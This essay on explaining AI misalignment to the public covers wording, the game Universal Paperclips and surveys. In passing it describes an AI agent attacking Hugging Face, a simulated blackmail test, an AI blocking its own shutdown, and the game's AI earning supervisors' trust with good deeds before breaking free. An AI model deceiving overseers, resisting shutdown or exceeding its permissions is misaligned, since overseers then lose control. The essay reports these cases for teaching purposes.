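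Bender's broader objection is that people understand a sentence by working out what its author must have meant, and do this by reflex even when a machine produced the text, "imagining a mind that isn't there". In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple chatbot that mostly turned people's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that he wouldn't see her conversation with it.

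Bender also worries that blaming the computer hides the people responsible, which is the concern behind the complaints about "rogue AI". An explainer who says "the AI wanted to break in" should name, in the same sentence, the company that built and tested it.

### What neutral wording can hide

Removing every human-like word creates other problems. For an experiment on wording, Hou and colleagues often made sentences more neutral by turning the AI from an actor into a tool, so that "AI is crafting content" became "AI is being used to produce content". That wording fits when a person writes a letter with a chatbot. In the Hugging Face incident, it would falsely suggest that people used AI agents to attack a company, when nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack.

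A mechanical description such as "the model produced a series of commands" is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do if someone blocks the next command. A person deciding whether to let an agent use a bank account needs that kind of prediction.

Neutral wording is also hard to keep up. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Mitchell that he and his co-author had tried to avoid all anthropomorphic language in their book on AI but gave up because it wasn't worth the trouble. Mitchell recalled a book whose author put special symbols around every mental term, which made the book awkward to read. She thought people could keep saying that a computer is "thinking" if they were careful not to take the word too literally.

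In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest a compromise in which we describe a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say that the character has beliefs and aims without saying that the model does. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. But if you ask a chatbot to reveal its object and then regenerate the answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

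Role-play is a good description of a chatbot that starts talking like a rogue computer from a film. But, as with the simulated blackmail, a system that is playing a part can still do harm if it can send email, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge. They were writing mainly about models that had not yet been trained with rewards, so the idea may fit current agents less well.

### An experiment with 815 readers

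Much of the case against human-like words is a prediction about how readers will react, and Hou and colleagues tested part of that prediction. Between January and May 2026, they collected 900 responses from people in the United States who had no background in computer science. They excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine reading questions correctly, which left 815.

Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages taken from three articles. Four groups read neutral explainers about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. For each topic, one group's text used human-like wording and the other's avoided it. For example, one text said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms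 behind them". A fifth group, of 97 people, read openly alarming articles.

The results are Bayes factors. A factor of 7 for no effect means the data were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. Hou and colleagues treated factors below 3 as inconclusive and factors above 10 as strong evidence. The factors in this table favor no effect unless marked otherwise.

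| Topic of the questions | Human-like wording, both technologies | Human-like wording, language models only | Alarming articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People losing control of AI | 7.1 | 1.9 (inconclusive) | 1.5 (inconclusive) |
| The AI system's responsibility for harm | 7.3 | 2.8 (inconclusive) | 2.2 (inconclusive) |
| The developer's responsibility | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| The user's responsibility | 6.7 | 2.6 (inconclusive) | 4.8 |
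| How much safety testing can achieve | 8.0 | 3.1 | 37 **for a change** |
| AI's effect on society | 8.2 | 6.6 | About 147,000 **for a change** |

Seven further measures concerned AI replacing doctors, teachers and other people. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favored no effect of wording on six measures and was inconclusive on the seventh.

Across both technologies, human-like wording made very little difference. It changed agreement that people may lose control of AI by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and the AI system's place in a ranking of three responsible parties by about 0.01. But the result on control was inconclusive for language models alone, the case most relevant to explaining misalignment.

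After reading the alarming articles, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points less favorably and their confidence in safety testing 0.32 points lower. These were the only clear changes among the 13 measures. The result on control is hard to interpret because the questions changed. Before reading, participants rated their agreement that people may rely too much on AI. Later, they rated their agreement that people may become unable to turn it off, which is harder to agree with. Agreement fell in all five groups, but by only 0.14 points among readers of the alarming articles, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the others. So the articles may have increased worry about losing control, although Hou and colleagues didn't test that comparison.

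Hou and colleagues also had participants describe a chatbot conversation before and after reading. Explainers that described language models in human-like terms didn't lead people to use more human-like language than neutral explainers did (the Bayes factor was about 18 in favor of no difference). The alarming articles seemed to increase such language. They call the evidence for this increase strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

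One reading session can't show what happens to people who hear for years that AI "thinks" and "wants". Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even a small effect could matter across a very large audience. Nearly nine in ten participants had already used a chatbot, which may have shaped their views enough that a few more pages of human-like wording made little difference.

The experiment also didn't test different wordings of a story about misalignment, which is the case an explainer faces. The four texts that differed in wording were neutral explanations. The alarming articles included Anthropic's account of its blackmail test, but everyone in that group read the original wording, so nobody knows whether a more neutral version would have had a different effect. Participants also weren't asked whether AI has feelings or motives, which is what a listener who hears that an AI "wants"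 to stay on is most likely to misunderstand. The results are a good reason not to worry about every "thinks" in an explanation, but they don't show that "wants" is harmless in a story about shutdown.

### One sentence at three levels

Suppose an AI system blocks a shutdown because being off would stop it from finishing a task. An explainer could describe this in three ways:

| Level | The sentence | What it gains | What it loses |
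|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants** | "The system wants to stay on so that it can finish its task." | It is short, and it leads listeners to expect that the system will try another way if the first one fails | It can suggest fear of death, and it leaves out the developer |
| **Acts as if** | "The system acts as if it wanted to stay on until its task is done." | It gives the same prediction without any claim about an inner life | It can sound evasive, or as if the system is only pretending and so can't do harm |
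| **Trained so that** | "The company rewarded the system for finishing tasks, and this made it likely to block a shutdown." | It gives a cause, shows who is responsible and suggests what to change | It is less help in predicting what the system will do next, and the cause may be wrong |

The sentence about training makes the boldest claim, though it sounds the most scientific. Observers can see that a system blocked a shutdown without knowing which part of its training led to this, or whether conflicting instructions did. An explainer should use that sentence only when there is evidence for the cause. A listener might also think the company deliberately taught the system to resist.

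"Acts as if" is the safest choice in writing or with a skeptical audience. It becomes tiring when repeated, so in a talk it is easier to say "wants" and explain the word once. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) gives similar advice to researchers who speak to the public. It suggests explaining what a mental term means in context. When listeners use such terms themselves, it suggests acknowledging that the shorthand is natural and then explaining the technology's actual limits.

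For a listener who has just said "it's just a program", the explanation could be:

> Yes, it's a program, and it may not feel anything. But nobody wrote out what it should do in each situation. A company trained it by rewarding results. When I say it "wants" to finish a task, I mean that if you block one way of finishing, it tends to find another. Switching it off would stop it from finishing, so it may try to get around that too, unless its training has taught it to let people switch it off.

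## Universal Paperclips and other games

*Universal Paperclips* is a free browser game in which the player takes the part of the AI, whereas most explanations of misalignment describe an AI from the outside. Frank Lantz, then director of New York University's Game Center, started it to teach himself JavaScript. He expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months. He announced the game on October 9, 2017, and according to Wired, 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days, most of them to the end. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017* gives a later total of two million.

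### From one clip to thirty septendecillion

Universal Paperclips opens with a counter at zero and a button that makes one paperclip. The player buys wire, makes clips and sells them. Each clip sells for 25 cents at first, and the player changes the price as demand rises or falls. With the first $5, the player can buy a machine that makes clips automatically. After that, the game involves less clicking and more planning.

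After about ten minutes, at 2,000 clips, the player starts to earn trust, which determines how much computing power the AI's human supervisors will allow it. The player uses each unit of trust to add a processor or memory. More computing power opens up new projects, such as an advertising jingle, a stock-market fund and the takeover of a rival company. Some projects earn more trust. According to the fan-written players' guide on Fandom, a cure for cancer earns 10 units, world peace 12 and a cure for male baldness 20. Late in this stage, the player can also give the supervisors "a small gift" of $500,000 in return for one more unit. The price doubles with each gift.

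With 100 units of trust, the player can release the HypnoDrones, a fleet of flying advertisements. The text on the button reads "a new era of trust". Once the player presses it, the figures for money and public demand disappear from the screen, and a new figure shows six octillion grams of available matter, roughly the mass of the Earth. The player builds drones and factories to turn all of it into paperclips.

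The player then builds space probes that copy themselves. Giving the probes more trust lets them do more, but also makes them more likely to abandon paperclips, which the game calls value drift. The drifted probes fight the loyal ones. When the player has used up all the matter in the universe, the defeated drifters offer the player a fresh start in another universe, with a small advantage. A player who refuses dismantles the remaining probes and factories, and finally the AI's own processors and memory, for the last scraps of wire. The count ends at 30 septendecillion clips, a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

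Fandom's guide estimates that reaching the release of the drones takes three to five hours of relaxed play, or less than one hour for an expert. Grouvee's *Universal Paperclips* page lists 9.2 hours for the main story, but its users have logged only nine completions. One of those users had read that the game takes three to eight hours.

### What players can learn from the inside

Lantz said in PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before* that he wanted the game to be "playable philosophy". In a longer interview, Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018), he said that players are intelligent people who become completely absorbed in making a number go up, for no reason outside the game. He wanted them to reach that state, then lean back and wonder about it.

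Playing Universal Paperclips is a good answer to people who say that a clever machine would never pursue a goal as silly as making paperclips. The player is clever and knows the clips are worthless, but still spends the evening making them. Players do stop when dinner is ready or the game gets dull, so a listener could reasonably ask why an AI wouldn't get bored too. People stop because they have other goals, and an AI might have none that would make it stop.

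Players also learn for themselves why gaining resources helps with almost any goal. Much of the advice on Fandom is about memory, processors and money, and the fastest strategy there is to buy no clip-making machines until the AI has a quantum computer. Players who follow this advice want memory only as a means to make paperclips, and would want it just as much in a game about making stamps.

The trust projects show why an AI with a bad goal might behave well for a long time. The player cures cancer because the supervisors then hand over more computing power. GamesBeat's *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis* described such triumphs as "check boxes to cross off". Lantz had planned from the beginning for players to prove their loyalty with one wonderful achievement after another, then throw it all "under the bus" as soon as they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spent some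 hours playing an early version, told Wired that the game's AI is being strategic, since it builds the drones but doesn't release them until it is ready. The AI's record looks excellent at 99 units of trust, and a teacher can use that moment to answer the objection that engineers would test a dangerous AI first.

The game never shows anyone dying. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* describes public demand for paperclips reaching 886 percent and adds, "I cannot tell what this means for the world at large." No figure on the screen measures how people are doing, so a player can easily press the button, get busy with the new controls and realize only later that there are no customers left. This is a memorable way to learn that a goal can leave out what matters, because the player forgot about people without wishing them any harm.

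Lantz also hoped to give people a feeling for exponential growth. A writer for Vice described a friend whose screen had long shown 0.000000000000 percent of the universe explored. Then the last digit moved, and within hours the figure had passed 20 percent. A figure that doubles at a steady rate needs about 40 doublings to get from the first visible digit to 1 percent, but fewer than seven more to reach 100 percent. The game helps people see how a process can look harmless for most of its duration. It isn't evidence about how fast real AI will improve, because Lantz and his wife Hilary, a software designer, chose the equations.

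### What the game leaves out

The AI's goal is printed on the game's first button. Nobody trains the AI, so the player never sees how a system could end up with a goal that its makers didn't choose. Someone who knows only the game may well conclude that the mistake was telling an AI to make paperclips, which is the same wrong conclusion people draw from the factory version of the story.

Value drift comes closest to filling this gap. The player builds probes to make paperclips, and some of them turn out to have other goals, which puts the player in the position of a developer. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces a late-game screen in which the player has lost 5.9 octillion of 77.6 octillion probes this way, or about one in 13. But the drift is simply a risk that rises with trust, and no flaw in the probes' training explains it. It is also easy to miss, and the PCGamesInsider.biz interviewer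 mistook the drifted probes for "other galactic races".

Playing as the AI can mislead players, because they feel a craving to see the number rise and may assume that a real AI would feel it too. An explainer who has said that a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything should repeat this after the game.

People who have written about the game took different things from it. A reader of Slow Boring, a politics newsletter, called the thought experiment and the game "the real revelation on AI safety". A student of games writing for Critical Video Game Studies saw a market simulation about the tycoon of a paperclip company. After three hours and 700 million clips, the reviewer in Business Insider's *This addictive free paperclip game is also a terrifying lesson* was struck by how little there was left to do, and the headline was about how AI will make people unnecessary. Another critic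 saw a parallel with capitalism. How-To Geek's *A Clicker Game About Paperclips Changed How I Think About Gaming* drew a lesson about games. When Lantz was asked whether the average player takes away the lessons he had in mind, he said he might be describing "something that's not really happening".

Jokes like the hypnotic drones and the cure for baldness make the game fun, but they can also make AI risk easier to dismiss for someone who already thinks it is science fiction. One Grouvee user titled a review "Waste of Time, Fun to Talk About" and recalled giving progress reports to a wife who rolled her eyes. A description of the game probably won't impress anyone who hasn't played it, and a committed skeptic is unlikely to spend five hours playing.

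### Role-playing the people around the AI

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise led by a facilitator, players act as governments and technology companies racing to build very powerful AI. Usually 8 to 12 people play, in teams of two or three. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then decides what happens.

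*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games, almost 200 hours of play. It reports that players running companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. This finding can help a listener who can't imagine why a developer would release a system without checking it properly. It does little to explain misalignment itself, because the facilitator decides how safe an advanced AI turns out to be. The players also weren't typical of the public, since at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

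In one variant of Lantz's game, the Machine Learning Simulator on Hugging Face, the player makes machine-learning models instead of paperclips.

### Whether anyone understands more afterward

No published study seems to have measured whether people understand misalignment better after playing any of these games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the impressions of three facilitators who helped create the exercise, and in 2024 they described an evaluation of its participants as forthcoming. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) called the method promising after more than 30 events, based on "preliminary findings". *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) argues that *Universal Paperclips* leads players to think like a machine, but Schmalzer reached this view by analyzing the game.

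In *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, Pisan (2026) describes opening a university course for 46 students with Universal Paperclips. The students recorded their milestones in a shared spreadsheet, then wrote two or three pages relating what they had done in the game to five ideas, including instrumental convergence and whether blame for a harmful AI lies with its designers. Pisan makes no claims about what the students learned.

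A before-and-after survey is easy to run at a talk or class, but the choice of questions matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the before and after answers of 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Afterward, 35 percent were more confident in their estimates of the risk and 8 percent were less so. Newcomers gained the most confidence. People can become surer of an estimate without being able to explain the reasoning behind it, so a test of a game should ask players to explain that reasoning.

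One short question about a case outside the game could test whether players have understood it: "A city tells an AI to cut waiting times for buses. Why might the AI try to get more computers, although nobody told it to?" An answer should count as correct if it says that more computing power would help the AI plan the buses, but not if it says that the AI is greedy or has become conscious. A second version could ask about an AI that has to attract visitors to a museum. Half the players should get the bus question before the game and the museum question after it, and the other half should get them in the opposite order. Using two questions avoids repetition, which is why Hou and colleagues changed their questions about losing control between surveys. Swapping the order keeps a difference in difficulty from being mistaken for learning. The person marking the answers shouldn't know which were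 written before the game. A second group should read a one-page version of the story instead of playing, since a game that takes hours ought to teach more than a page that takes two minutes to read.

Even one class can give a rough answer. Suppose 10 students go from a wrong answer to a right one and 2 go from right to wrong. If the game made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4 percent of the time. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would happen about 15 percent of the time, so with that result the teacher should try another class before drawing a conclusion.

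### A plan for a one-hour class

Students should play for 25 minutes, which is long enough to automate production and start spending trust but far too short to reach the drones. The teacher should therefore play a second game to 100 units of trust beforehand and leave it open on the classroom screen. Preparing it may take an evening. Wired's reporter ran short of memory and was stuck for hours until Lantz explained how to add more through the browser's console.

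| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Each student writes an answer to the bus or the museum question |
| 5–30 | Students play in pairs and note everything they buy and why |
| 30–35 | The teacher releases the drones on the classroom screen and asks what has disappeared |
| 35–55 | The class discusses three questions |
| 55–60 | Each student answers the other written question |

The class should stop playing *Universal Paperclips* when the drones are released, and the teacher can describe the ending in a minute. The later stages take hours, and one player on the game's RAWG page found them "a drag" and confusing.

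The three questions are:

1. **What did you buy that doesn't make paperclips, and why did you want it?** Students will mention memory, processors and money. The teacher can then ask which of these they would still need if the game were about stamps.
2. **When did you last think about the people?** Most students will probably admit that they hadn't. If someone says the AI must hate humans, the teacher can ask whether the student did.
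3. **Where did your goal come from, and where would a real AI's come from?** In the game, Lantz wrote it on a button. A company trains a real AI by rewarding results, and the AI may learn something else, as the game-playing system did when it ran past the coin. Students who say that the company should simply have picked a better goal than paperclips need to hear about the coin before they leave.

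## Testing an explanation before relying on it

A listener can understand an explanation of misalignment and reject it, as the journalist Franzen did, or misunderstand it and come away alarmed. An explainer needs to measure understanding separately from worry, because a survey of worry alone would count the alarmed listener as a success and Franzen as a failure.

Published tests rarely check whether people understood the explanation. Engagious measured reactions and persuasion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. These results may help a campaigner choose a topic, but people can find a message compelling even if they have misunderstood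 it. The method also only ranks messages against one another, so even the top message might not convince many people.

The Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured risk estimates, confidence and priorities. Nate Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. After the talk, the average risk estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Nobody asked respondents to explain why AI might be dangerous. Hou and colleagues did set reading questions, but used them to exclude careless readers.

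### The AI Impacts polls

In 2024, AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans across four polls, 500 of them in the main poll. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the work "small and scrappy", but the polls included a control text, which most tests of this kind lack.

Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short texts, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Ten of the texts argued that AI threatens humanity. The eleventh, a control, had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music.

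In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent didn't change them. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. If the percentages cover all 500 people, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the arguments had any overall effect.

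Wilson got a much more impressive result than AI Impacts did, with 79 of 100 people saying that a short text had made them more concerned. The texts differed, but so did the way change was measured. Wilson asked readers to judge how far their own views had moved, whereas AI Impacts asked for an estimate twice and calculated the change.

The first AI Impacts poll, of about 40 people, listed counterarguments under each argument. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* follows the argument about competent AIs with the reply that AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for humans. In that poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1 percent of the time. Estimates rose overall in later polls, which left out the counterarguments.

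That comparison uses separate polls, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, people will hear objections outside a survey, and an explanation that stops persuading them when they do isn't much use. A reader of the results suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which would help show whether people were responding to the objection itself or just to learning that one exists.

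The way people gave their answers also affected the numbers. Some typed a figure, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. People who used buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, thinks buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. An explainer who compares two versions of a story should therefore use the same answer format for both.

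The arguments that raised estimates most were about human conflicts of values, catastrophic technologies and events moving too fast to control. The second-species argument, which compares humans' position with that of gorillas or orangutans, was in the next group, along with two other arguments about powerful AI agents. So the most persuasive arguments were mostly not about misalignment. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it included a 5 percent chance of extinction. The median participant had started at 11 percent, so the experts' lower figure may have been reassuring.

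### Why the music text matters

Readers rated the music text the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the three worst at raising estimates of the risk. Someone who read the results pointed out that the text is a good argument that AI will contribute to music, which may well explain the rating. But the rating is a poor measure, because people can find a text compelling without thinking that it supports the conclusion the explainer cares about.

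To say that an argument "works", one has to show that it does better than a text that gives no reason to believe the conclusion. If AI Impacts had tested only the second-species argument and it had averaged 2.7 out of 5, that would look like moderate success. It would no longer look like success if a text about music got the same score.

The ranking is also unreliable because each text had only about 45 readers. All eleven average ratings were between 2 and 3. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, chance alone could easily make two equally compelling texts differ by nearly half a point.

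Some individual answers were hard to make sense of. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the risk from 26 percent to zero.

### Lessons from science teaching

Without figures on how listeners misread misalignment stories, the best guide is research on analogies in science teaching. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes eight ways in which analogies gave medical students false ideas.

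One of the analogies compares blood vessels to household pipes. It helps students see that a narrow vessel resists blood flow. But blood vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats, and both affect the flow in ways that rigid pipes with steady pressure don't show. The students knew that blood vessels are flexible, but they still tended to ignore the effects of stretching or to assume that it mattered only because it changed the vessel's width. Spiro and colleagues found misconceptions like this even when teachers and textbooks had stressed an analogy's limits.

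A listener may likewise know that AI isn't magic and still conclude from the Midas story that everything depends on how people word a request. Adding "of course, AI isn't a genie" won't correct that. Spiro and colleagues recommend adding a second analogy that corrects the first, as the coin example does after Midas. They give no figures for how common the misconceptions were. They also accept that a simple analogy can be good enough for people who won't study the subject further, and most audiences for a talk about AI won't.

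Analogies can also make people overconfident. In a study by Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, 61 students read 37 short statements about geology and rated how likely they were to understand a text on each subject. Half the students saw versions with a comparison added, for example that magma rises through rock as oil rises above vinegar. Their average rating was 3.45 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for the others.

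In a second experiment, 54 other students read the same statements within texts of about 1,000 words and then took a test. The comparisons no longer raised students' confidence and didn't improve test scores. On two of the six topics they seemed to lower scores, though the evidence was borderline. With or without comparisons, students expected to get about 1.2 more of the five questions right than they did.

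None of these texts explained how the comparison matched the geology, so the results don't count against analogies that a teacher explains properly. But a ten-second mention of Midas is rather like the short statements about magma. Listeners may feel they understand the point about AI simply because they know the story.

Asking "Do you understand?", as AI Impacts did, is therefore not enough. Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) report in *When Analogies Harm* that when students read several science texts, the correlation between how well they think they understood each one and their test scores is typically only about 0.27. Analogies can make these judgments less accurate for students who don't check whether they could explain the idea. Griffin and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices, such as toilets, and gave much lower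 ratings after trying to write an explanation.

Some analogies improve understanding. *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub* (Guy, Kashima and colleagues, 2013) tested an analogy between carbon dioxide in the air and water in a bath, which both build up as long as more goes in than comes out. The analogy helped students solve a problem about stabilizing carbon dioxide when the emissions figures were given in words, but not when they were given in a graph. Students who used the analogy also tended to favor stronger action on climate change. Tests of AI stories should measure understanding and policy preferences separately, as this study did.

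People can know a fact without being able to use it. *Risk communication on climate* describes a task in which participants learned that emissions were about double the amount of carbon dioxide leaving the air. Even so, 84 percent drew graphs that were impossible given how the gas accumulates. Nearly two thirds claimed that the amount in the air could level off while emissions stayed above removal. A quiz on the fact alone might have missed these errors.

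Teaching can probably correct misconceptions. *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education* combined 218 studies with 18,051 students and found a very large average benefit of 1.1 standard deviations. The true benefit is probably smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. The average also includes teaching methods other than analogies.

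These findings are more useful for designing a test of an AI story than for predicting its results. The education researchers Brown and Clement noted that most research on teaching with analogies assumes that students know little about the new subject. But most people already have ideas about AI, from chatbots or films, and a story has to compete with those. Students also expect a test, whereas people at a public talk may only half listen. A geology teacher can mark an answer against what is known about rocks, but a test about misalignment can show only whether someone understood the claim, not whether it is true.

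### A test an explainer can run

Suppose the explainer wants to test the version of the paperclip story in which a company trains an AI to do scientific research and training leaves it valuing a tiny, worthless shape. A short written test could go like this:

1. Ask people to retell the story as they would to a friend. This should come first, because later questions may give them hints. Check whether they know where the AI's goal came from and why it needed materials. Gray and Holyoak stress that learners have to understand why the familiar case behaves as it does before they can apply it to anything else.
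2. Ask, "What would have prevented this?" The most revealing answer is "clearer orders", because nobody in the story ordered the AI to make the shape.
3. Describe a new case. For example: "A hospital trains a robot to bring medicine to patients who need it. During training, those patients are always in the beds by the window, and the robot makes no mistakes. What could go wrong in another ward?" A good answer is that the robot may have learned to go to the window. An answer about a robot that resents its work is a misreading.
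4. Ask how worried people are, and keep this score separate from the others.

The second question needs a marking scheme, which the explainer should write before seeing any answers:

| What would have prevented it? | How to mark it |
|---|---|
| "They should have told it not to hurt anyone." | Misreading: the listener thinks the order was at fault |
| "They should have treated it better." | Misreading: the listener thinks the AI wanted revenge |
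| "They should have tested it in more situations." | Understood, though tests may not catch everything |
| "They shouldn't have made it so powerful before they knew what it was aiming for." | Understood |
| "Nothing, because this could never happen." | Not a misreading. Ask which part couldn't happen |

The scheme depends on the story. For the Midas story, "a better wish" is partly right, and the explainer should ask how Midas could have thought of everything the wish needed to include.

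The hospital question matters because people can repeat a comparison without using it to think. Gentner and Gentner's *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983) raised the possibility that people who describe electricity as flowing water are only borrowing the words. Donnelly and McDaniel's *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* tested basic details and inferences separately, and an explainer should likewise score the retelling apart from the hospital question.

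Two people should mark the answers without knowing which version each listener heard. A third person may first need to remove words that reveal the version, such as "paperclip". If both markers call half the answers misreadings, they would agree about half the time by chance, so 60 percent agreement would mean the marking scheme needs revision.

The explainer should assign people to versions at random and give one group a control text of the same length, such as the one about AI and music. The control group can't retell the story, but it can still answer the hospital question. If it does as well as the people who read the story, the story taught nothing that the question measures. It is also useful to give another group a plain explanation without a story, to test whether the story itself helps.

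### How many people to ask

Suppose 50 percent of listeners misread the current version, and the explainer hopes that a new one will reduce this to 35 percent. A common standard is to accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, and to want an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. These correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The number of people needed for each version is roughly:

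(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 166

A slightly more exact formula gives 170 people per version, or 340 in total. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants on Prolific, and at that rate 340 would cost about $530. Written answers take longer, so a realistic budget would be higher.

The number needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

| Misreading rate falls from 50 percent to | People needed for each version |
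|---|---|
| 40 percent | about 390 |
| 35 percent | about 170 |
| 30 percent | about 93 |
| 20 percent | about 39 |
| 10 percent | about 20 |

With 20 people per version, a test would detect a real fall in the misreading rate from 50 to 35 percent at best about one time in six. A typical result would be 10 misreadings for the old version and 7 for the new one. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 40 percent of the time.

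Twenty people are enough to find out what kinds of mistakes listeners make. If one listener in ten has a particular misreading, it has an 88 percent chance of appearing at least once when 20 people retell the explanation. A small group can also expose a very bad explanation. If 16 out of 20 people misread it, the true rate among similar listeners is probably between about 58 and 92 percent, and the explainer should rewrite it without waiting for a larger test.

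Small groups are much less useful for showing that an explanation is good. If 10 out of 20 people misread it, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. Even if none of the 20 misread it, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent, which would mean 28 people misreading it in an audience of 200.
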